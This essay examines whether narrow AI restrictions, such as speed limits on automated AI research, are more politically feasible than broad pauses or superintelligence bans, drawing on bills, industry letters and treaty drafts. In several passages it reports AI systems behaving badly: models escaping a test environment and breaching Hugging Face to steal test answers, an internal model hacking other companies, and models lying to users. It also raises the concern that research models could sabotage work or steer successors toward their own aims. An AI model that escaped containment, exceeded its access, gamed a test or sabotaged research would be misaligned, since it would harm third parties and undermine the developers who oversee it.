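# Are Narrow Bans on Specific AI Activities More Politically Feasible than Broad Ones?

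## What narrow and broad AI restrictions are

Governments can restrict artificial intelligence (AI) narrowly, by banning one defined activity, such as letting AI systems develop their successors without supervision, or broadly, by halting the development of advanced AI in general. They can also let companies build what they like, provided the companies publish their safety plans and report accidents. People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about which of these to attempt, and part of their disagreement is more about politics than technology. A strict rule does little good unless a legislature passes it and later legislatures keep it. The usual argument for narrow rules is that they are more likely to pass and to last, because a ban on one practice threatens fewer companies and users than a ban on a whole field.

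In the United States the choice is now a practical one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December 2026 Congress had before it three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at the time. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal testing body limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft has sponsors from both parties, but with only one Republican backer it is far short of a majority. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

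### Three kinds of restriction

An activity-specific, or narrow, restriction forbids, delays or sets conditions on one defined activity and leaves other AI activities unrestricted. For example, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). Another example is a speed limit, which is a required wait between finishing a stronger model and using it to help build the next one.

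A broad pause is a temporary or indefinite halt to the development of advanced AI in general. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for one in an open letter in 2023. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed.

A disclosure regime requires developers to publish or report plans, tests and incidents but forbids little or nothing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used only inside the company. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress think tank, that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. They add that neither would have obliged OpenAI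 to reveal that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

The labels narrow and broad are relative. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) described the ban as permanent, while Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as a line drawn on "one type of AI". The ban looks narrow compared with a halt to all frontier training, but broad compared with a rule on a single research practice, because it would prohibit superintelligence however developers tried to build it.

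### What makes a restriction narrow

Narrowness has at least four dimensions: the activity covered, the actors covered, the duration and the instrument.

When people call an AI restriction narrow, most have in mind the activity it covers, but a narrowly worded rule can have broad effects. A moratorium on new data centres, which some members of Congress have proposed, would cover a single type of building but affect almost everything that people do with AI. Fist and colleagues object to it for this reason, arguing that it would slow AI research and also block the use of new computing power for other problems.

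A rule may bind everyone, only large developers, or a single firm. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that export controls led Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to suspend two models entirely for several weeks in the summer of 2026. The restriction was total for users of those models, but the rest of the industry kept operating.

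Restrictions also differ in how long they last. Some end after a fixed period, some end when certain conditions are met, and some are permanent. A 2025 statement with over 50,000 signatories called for a prohibition on superintelligence that would end once scientists broadly agreed that the technology was safe and the public supported it. The AI Safety Newsletter covered the statement as a call for a "superintelligence moratorium". Nobody can know in advance how long such a ban would last, or whether it would ever end.

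A restriction can be a criminal ban, a licence, a cut in funding or a voluntary norm. Khanna's bill would impose criminal penalties for disabling safeguards. The MONITOR Act, another of the three bills in Congress, would require developers to get a licence before they release an advanced model. A funding rider is a clause in a spending law that forbids using public money for a named purpose, and it lapses unless legislators renew it. It doesn't apply to privately funded work, which limits its reach in AI because companies fund most frontier development themselves.

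These dimensions can vary independently. A permanent criminal ban on one research practice, binding on everyone, covers a narrow activity but is severe in every other respect. A six-week halt to all training at one company covers much more activity, but it is brief and binds only that company. A narrow rule may pass easily because its subject is limited, or equally because it expires, exempts private firms or carries no penalties.

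### Adoption and durability

Political feasibility is the chance that a government adopts a rule and that the rule then survives. Adoption and durability require different evidence.

The best evidence of adoption is a rule in force, such as a signed statute, a final regulation or a spending clause. Polls, petitions, lists of sponsors, industry endorsements and official proposals are only loosely related to a restriction's chances of adoption. In January 2024 the US government used emergency powers to gather information privately from frontier developers, and that September it proposed a regulation to make the reporting permanent. Fist and colleagues note that it never finalised the regulation. The proposal would have required only disclosure, so being mild was not enough to get it adopted.

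A rule's durability depends on whether it stays in force, whether people obey it and whether it keeps its scope. Renewals and failed attempts at repeal are evidence that it stays in force. Inspections, prosecutions and known violations help show whether people obey it. Changes in scope are the easiest to overlook, because a rule can stay in force for decades while exemptions narrow it or people alter the activity just enough to fall outside its definition.

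Outsiders find compliance particularly hard to judge when the rule is a company's own promise and the company also decides whether the promise's conditions have been met. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if its models reach a risk level its safety policy calls "critical". In July 2026 two of its models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that several outside experts believed the episode might have crossed the critical threshold. OpenAI withdrew one of the models from research use but had not confirmed whether the threshold had been met.

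Long survival can also make a rule look stronger than it is. According to the selection objection, narrow bans last because they forbid things few powerful actors wanted to do. A ban that held against a determined, well-funded opponent is better evidence of durability than several bans that nobody tried to break.

### Automated AI development and recursive self-improvement

The current debate centres on a narrow restriction on automated AI development, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between two roles. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code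 for the experiments, monitor them, fix bugs and assemble data. AI tools have proved most useful for the engineering. One participant, an employee of a frontier developer, described using them to produce around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

Toner and colleagues call AI R&D "automated" when any use of AI speeds it up, and reserve "full automation" for a process that AI systems drive entirely. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes a finer scale that divides the work into more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5.

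| Rating | What AI contributes to the task |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing |
| 1, marginal | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2, assists | Faster or better work on parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task, under close human direction |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a general request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
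| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic has applied this scale to its own research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of that work, and more than 90% was rated "collaborates" or higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a person can approve work rated "leads" without understanding it.

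The scale also shows that how much a narrow rule covers depends heavily on how it is defined. A ban on all AI involvement at level 3 or above would stop nearly everything Anthropic's researchers now do, which would amount to a broad pause for that company. A ban on level 5 alone would still allow even the work that Claude leads.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than humans would set off an "intelligence explosion". In a rough sketch of how this would work today, a company trains a model that handles some research tasks well. Its staff use the model, often before its public release, to help build the next one, which then takes over more tasks from people. If this continues until AI systems run the whole process, and there is no lasting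 bottleneck such as a shortage of computing power, each generation could arrive sooner than the one before.

The loop can run through a mixture of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself prove that the loop has closed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, gains in research ability reproduce from one development cycle to the next faster than research gets harder. If each gain leads to another 0.8 times as large in the next cycle, the gains shrink (1, 0.8, 0.64) and their total never exceeds five times the first. At 1.2 times, they grow (1, 1.2, 1.44) and the total has no ceiling.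 On this account, the turning point depends on the ratio, and a model need not reach any particular level of intelligence to cross it.

Experts disagree about whether AI development is near such a point. In June 2026 Anthropic described three possible futures, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026): the trend stalls, AI does most of the work while humans set the direction, or AI systems begin to design their own successors. The specialists at the Georgetown workshop tended to fall into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to high levels of automation and the other an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter, because each camp would interpret it according to its own assumptions. The participants did broadly agree that an explosive scenario is possible and justifies preparation. Their main worries were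 that people would understand less of what goes on inside AI research and have less time to react to its results.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies raised these worries in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

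The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Notebookcheck, a technology site, found 1,293 by Thursday morning of that week, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

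Support was uneven below that level. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a count from the first evening that found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including DeepMind. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, those were 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of employees, respectively. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. The letter is good evidence of what senior people in the industry were willing to say in public, but much weaker evidence of what most employees think.

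The letter is even weaker evidence for any particular policy. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the ones he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Others went further in personal comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would voluntarily start designing mechanisms before the government stepped in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter played down a danger he considers far more serious. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and judged that the letter went about as far as it could without losing signatures.

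Because of that ambiguity, "pacing" could describe many different measures. Fist and colleagues list some of the undecided questions: which research activities it should cover, whether the test should be the speed of those activities or the kind of capability they produce, and where the freed talent and computing power should go. The economist Noah Smith, introducing a shorter version of their argument by Fist and Khan, called the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the pacing debate. A government that granted the signatories' request in full would still have to choose between restricting that practice, halting frontier development, and requiring companies to report on their work. The signatories did not say which of these they thought could become law and stay in force.

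## The case for restricting only automated AI development

Supporters of a narrow rule would restrict automated AI development and leave most other uses of AI alone. Their main argument is that slowing automated development would give every other safeguard more time to work. Testing a model, securing it against theft and passing laws about it take months or years, and faster, automated research could produce the next model before anyone has finished examining the last one.

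A week after the letter, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals. The paper adds that a model good enough to run AI research may also be good enough to sabotage it, or to train its successor to serve the model's aims instead of the developer's. Keeping the newest models out of research delays the point at which they could do this.

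Evidence that the process is speeding up has grown since the summer. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Fist and Khan's guest post for Noahpinion describes an open-ended safety research project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. They add that such results do not show when full automation will arrive.

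Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of a narrow limit who also opposes a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the third. For someone who holds these views, a limit on self-improvement allows more time at the most dangerous stage without giving up the technology.

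### The proposals

Scientists proposed an early version of the idea. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a list of "red lines" that AI should never cross. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". The others concerned seeking power, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving developers or regulators.

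The Beijing wording requires a human to approve the work and take part in it, but the signatories did not specify who, so a manager at the company could presumably give the approval. Most of the work that Claude now leads at Anthropic, with a person correcting and approving it, would probably comply. The statement has no legal force, but it supports the case for a narrow restriction because scientists from rival countries were able to agree on the same limit.

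Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a government agency approves the activity. The ban would also cover models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. These details come from Stan's account of a summary that Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC in late September 2026, before introducing the bill.

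The rest of the bill is much broader. The new agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, audit them, and write standards for test environments and emergency shutdown. It would also regulate the advanced chips that developers use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report directly to the agency. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, and anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. The bill would ask the administration to seek enforceable agreements and use targeted export controls to deter China and other adversaries from building dangerous AI.

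Khanna's bill combines a narrow ban with a broad licensing regime, and the two are hard to separate because the ban ends only when the agency approves the activity. A legislator who wanted to forbid unsupervised self-improvement but disliked federal licensing would have to accept or reject both. If Congress rejected the bill, the vote would not show whether the ban would have passed alone.

Amodei's speed limit, which he proposed on 30 November 2026, would delay automated AI development instead of banning it. In a passage quoted by Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Amodei argues that people wrongly treat recursive self-improvement as something a company either does or doesn't do. Companies have used AI for years for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor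 with no human intervention or understanding, which Amodei calls "full RSI" and considers too dangerous for any company to attempt. He proposes a limit between these extremes, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could help improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The speed limit is one of five principles in Amodei's outline for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the essay, summarises the others. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Capability thresholds would stop the training or deployment of models whose safety and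 security had not kept pace with their capabilities. These thresholds could halt frontier development at a company that fell behind on safety, so Amodei's proposal is also broader than the speed limit, its best-known clause.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to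 safety and security work. These steps are probably a bigger sacrifice than the 14-day wait, but they are temporary and Anthropic alone decides when they end.

The AI Futures Project's rule would be much stricter. Companies could use an AI model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Unlike Amodei's limit, this would cover every recent model, including one only slightly better than its predecessor. The group also considered a fixed ceiling on the capability of models used for research, but thought the age rule simpler. Ideally, the group would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. The rule is one of four options. The group's ideal is another of them, a cap on each company's total risk as judged by independent assessors, but it considers that cap harder to run well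 and easier for companies or a hostile government to manipulate.

State politicians have taken up the idea too. California lawmakers introduced a package on 7 December 2026 that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker that would limit the share of computing power the five fastest-moving companies could devote to self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and companies would have to file monthly safety reports for independent verification.

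### How a waiting period slows the loop

A waiting period sets a minimum length for each cycle of AI self-improvement. Under a 60-day wait, a model finished on 1 January could not help with research until early March, and any successor it helped build would come later still. However fast research became, there could be at most about six cycles a year. This limit would matter little if each new generation took a year to build anyway, but it would matter a great deal if AI could cut that to a few weeks. The AI Futures Project expects its own rule to have the largest effects where progress is fastest and most dangerous.

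Olle Häggström, a critic who thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally, estimated how long the 14-day version would delay a runaway process. He assumed that the process would need six more generations of Claude to escape human control and that research would stop completely during each wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. The table applies the same multiplication to the other proposals.

| Wait before a new model may assist research | Most turns of the loop per year | Total delay over six generations |
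|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's pledge) | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 6 | About 1 year |
| 90 days (Amodei's higher figure) | 4 | About 1.5 years |
| Nine months (AI Futures Project) | 1.3 | 4.5 years |

The delays are upper estimates for six generations, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait. Häggström suspects that six generations is too many, which would make the delays shorter still. Even so, the proposals differ more in strength than their similar wording suggests. A legislature that adopts a "speed limit" could get either a brief formality or one of the strictest rules ever imposed on the industry.

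### Why narrowness should help

A narrow ban may hold partly because people can easily name what it forbids. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who cannot fully communicate or trust each other often coordinate on whatever option stands out to all of them, now called a focal point. In his example from the Second World War, the two sides could tacitly agree on "no gas", but "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. A rule that AI must never build its successor without human approval has some of the same simplicity. Rival companies or countries could adopt it without first agreeing on how much AI progress is safe.

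Amodei's analysis weakens this argument. If self-improvement is a spectrum, the clear line is at the far end, where no human is involved, and companies could automate nearly everything before reaching it. Moving the line closer to present practice means choosing a number, and nothing makes 60 days stand out from 50 or 100. A law can make an arbitrary number stand out, as speed limits do, but only after somebody has won the argument over what it should be. Either end also poses serious problems of definition. Still, as the AI Futures Project points out, a number has an advantage over case-by-case judgments of risk because outsiders can check it and officials have less room to favour or punish particular companies.

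Supporters also expect few losers. The California bill would cover five companies, and Khanna's agency would focus on four. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would not have to change anything, nor would a small firm that builds products on an existing model. But the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that when a rule's costs fall on a few organisations and its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else, those organisations have a strong reason to fight it, while the public has little reason to defend it. The small number of losers is also much less of an advantage if they are among the richest companies in the world.

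AI is unusual because some of those likely to lose from limits have asked for them. Parekh recalls that in September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's first call for a slowdown within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. But the supporters endorsed a general plan before Amodei had said how long the delay should be, and it is easier to agree that everyone should slow down than to accept a specific delay to one's own next model.

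A narrow rule would also preserve most of the benefits that people already get from AI. Under a waiting period alone, a company could sell a new model as soon as it was finished, and would have to wait only to use it in its own capability research. The AI Futures Project adds that companies now often use their best models internally before the public sees them, and that its rule would probably reverse this order, giving society more time to respond. But a rule that slows automated research would also delay any benefits the research would have produced sooner, such as better medicines, and supporters have to argue that the extra safety is worth the delay.

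Finally, people can support a narrow rule for different reasons. Those who expect an intelligence explosion would see the rule as essential. The AI Futures Project suggests that those who don't expect one might accept the rule because they think it would change little. Under a broad pause, these sceptics would have to give up a great deal to prevent something they don't believe will happen.

A narrow bill needs as many votes in Congress as a broad one, but its sponsors have to persuade fewer people of a contested claim about AI. This advantage depends on keeping the bill narrow. Khanna and Amodei have each attached the restriction to wider powers over training and release, and Bonta and Becker have attached theirs to monthly reporting. They had practical reasons, since somebody has to inspect the companies and decide when a ban should end or a cap should move. But each additional provision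 that a narrow rule needs gives opponents more to object to.

### The selection objection

Even if narrow rules tend to pass and last, this may be because they require little change. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the classic version of this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states usually keep their treaty commitments, and had concluded that punishing violations was not very important. Downs and his co-authors replied that states might comply because the treaties required little beyond what they would have done anyway.

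They called the size of this change the "depth of cooperation". Under a shallow treaty, a state gains little by cheating, so it complies even if nobody would punish it. A deeper treaty requires a state to give up something it wants, so the state gains more by cheating and the treaty needs a larger penalty to hold. High compliance without enforcement may therefore indicate that a treaty is shallow, and it would be a mistake to expect the same compliance from a deeper treaty with equally weak enforcement.

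By this measure, several of the AI proposals look shallow. Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its successor without human help, so a ban on the fully automated version would at first forbid something no company can do. Every company would comply, but their compliance would not show how the ban would fare once the technology worked. Anthropic chose its own 14-day wait, presumably at a length it could tolerate. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not see the new measures as a heavy burden.

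The nine-month rule shows that a narrow restriction can still require major changes. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and under the rule their researchers would have to go back to much older tools. Companies would have a strong reason to cheat, so the AI Futures Project wants auditors to be able to inspect what a model is doing and judge whether it counts as AI research. The objection therefore does not rule out narrow rules that matter, but it does suggest that the most important ones will not be especially easy to pass or enforce.

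Defenders can reply that a shallow rule may become deep later without any change in its wording. A ban on fully automated development would begin to restrict companies when full automation became possible. By then it would already be law, and companies would have to get it repealed or weakened, which is often harder than stopping a new bill. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that early, moderate limits set a precedent and teach officials how to run stricter ones. This reply is plausible, but it depends on the law surviving once it starts to restrict companies. That is when they would have the most reason to fight it, and they might find it easier to get its definition of full automation narrowed than to get the law repealed.

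Another reply is that companies may want to hold back but be afraid to do it alone. A rule can then change behaviour substantially even though no company bound by it objects, because it assures each one that its rivals will wait too. Anthropic is a possible example. It waits 14 days voluntarily, while Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. If Amodei's stated preference is sincere, a binding rule would add 46 to 76 days per model, a delay that Anthropic would accept but will not risk alone. Häggström draws a harsher conclusion from the same gap. He argues that a company which believes it may destroy the world should delay regardless of what its competitors do.

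### The charge of self-interest

Critics of Amodei doubt that his preference is sincere or think its sincerity doesn't matter. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was using fear to get rules passed and blamed it for state regulation that hurt start-ups.

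Karpf (2026) made a more detailed version of this argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to Amodei's first essay in September, before the speed limit existed. He accepts that Amodei is worried about AI but thinks commercial ambition comes first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf argues that all of the proposals in Amodei's essay benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. In particular, Amodei wanted the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic had already begun, which would burden its competitors more.

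Karpf was especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Amodei had compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replied that supervision works in banking because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Without that, he argued, evaluators paid much less than the staff around them would end up applying for jobs at the company. He likened the arrangement to the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

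The November essay answers part of this criticism, although Amodei does not present it as a reply to Karpf. He now proposes mandatory testing with the power to block a model, which goes well beyond asking companies to supervise themselves. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company that wanted one weak federal rule to replace many strict state ones would probably ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei's view that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care.

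The charge of regulatory capture is also weaker against the speed limit than against the auditing rules. A required audit costs little extra for a company that already has auditors. A waiting period most hurts the company that has just trained the strongest model, often Anthropic, because it cannot use its advantage straight away. Amodei's law would not apply to start-ups far from the frontier. Anthropic could still gain if a mild limit satisfied the public and prevented a stricter one, and the short wait it chose for itself gives critics some reason to suspect this. After an earlier Anthropic statement about slowing down, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

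Khanna tried to avoid such suspicions by basing his bill on conversations with AI safety non-profits instead of on what AI executives wanted. One of the non-profits was METR, which also evaluates Anthropic's models from inside the company. Karpf cites another critic's complaint that METR can't act as a real check because it is too small and depends too much on Anthropic's permission. Few people outside the industry know enough about automated AI research to write rules for it, so any narrow bill on the subject is likely to draw on experts whose independence its opponents can question.

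## The case for a broad pause or a ban on superintelligence

A speed limit or a ban on unsupervised self-improvement would block one way of reaching superintelligence, but a company could still pursue it by buying more chips, hiring more researchers and training larger models. Advocates of broader restrictions object to superintelligence itself. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a system far smarter than people, it makes little difference whether humans or AI did the research behind it. They also doubt that a few months' delay per model would be long enough to learn how to control one.

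Advocates of a broad pause or ban also have a technical reason not to start with a ban on automated AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should act before dangerous models exist. Until then, governments need only control training, which takes large clusters of chips. Once a company has a model that can do much of its AI research, a government must also control how people run that model, which requires more invasive inspection. On this view, a ban on automated AI research would begin to matter just as enforcement became harder.

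### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Under the sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system only had to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks to meet the first criterion, which the best models arguably do already. The later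 wording makes the ban less likely to cover existing products.

The second part of the definition resembles one in an earlier treaty draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which also defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity. Such a definition describes what the sponsors fear, but no laboratory could safely test whether a system meets it.

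The pause has a much clearer boundary. It would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release. Any delay in funding the department or confirming its leaders would therefore make the pause longer.

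The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. The last of these means the broad bill includes something like a narrow ban on self-improvement. Accounts differ on how strict this part is. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that show these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A strict ban on models that can deceive might take current products off the market, since Scher and colleagues observed in 2025 that models already lied to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

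People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building one.

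Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence had no number when they announced it. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its supporters include current AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself. The same day, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams reported would direct a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. The milder bill's bipartisan sponsorship is what one would expect if broader bills attract less support. But voluntary guidelines don't prohibit anything, so the contrast is poor evidence about how a narrow ban would do.

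### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders had already tried to restrict AI in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building and upgrading AI data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or the dense power supply that AI chips need. Existing data centres could keep running. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

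The moratorium would stay in place until Congress passed laws that require the government to approve AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to get local consent and provide union jobs. One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Each condition gives another group a reason to support the bill, but Congress has struggled to pass any AI law and would be unlikely to meet all the conditions soon.

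Some of the strongest supporters of a superintelligence ban reject this bill. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a statement from the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies unable to build data centres would put their money into better algorithms or build abroad. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. As algorithms improve, existing data centres could run far more powerful models.

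Leahy and Alfour also call the moratorium "unilateral disarmament", because data centres have military and scientific uses that rivals would keep developing. They want limits on such resources to take effect only once enough countries have agreed to them. But they think a country should ban superintelligence itself even if no other country does. The Sanders bill partly addresses their concern about rivals by barring exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, but it can't stop those countries from using the chips they already have or making their own.

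### Limiting both computing power and research

Scher and colleagues try to close both routes. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times as many operations as the agreement would allow. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Owners could keep large concentrations of AI chips only in monitored facilities. The cut-off would be the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

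A limit on computing power alone would get weaker every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If the trend continued, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take only 10^24 in just over two years, and training it would become legal. After five years, the limit would permit abilities that now require about 240 times as much computing. One invention alone, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

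A limit on research alone would fail too, because companies could get more capable models by using existing methods on more chips. The treaty also bans research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, but exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

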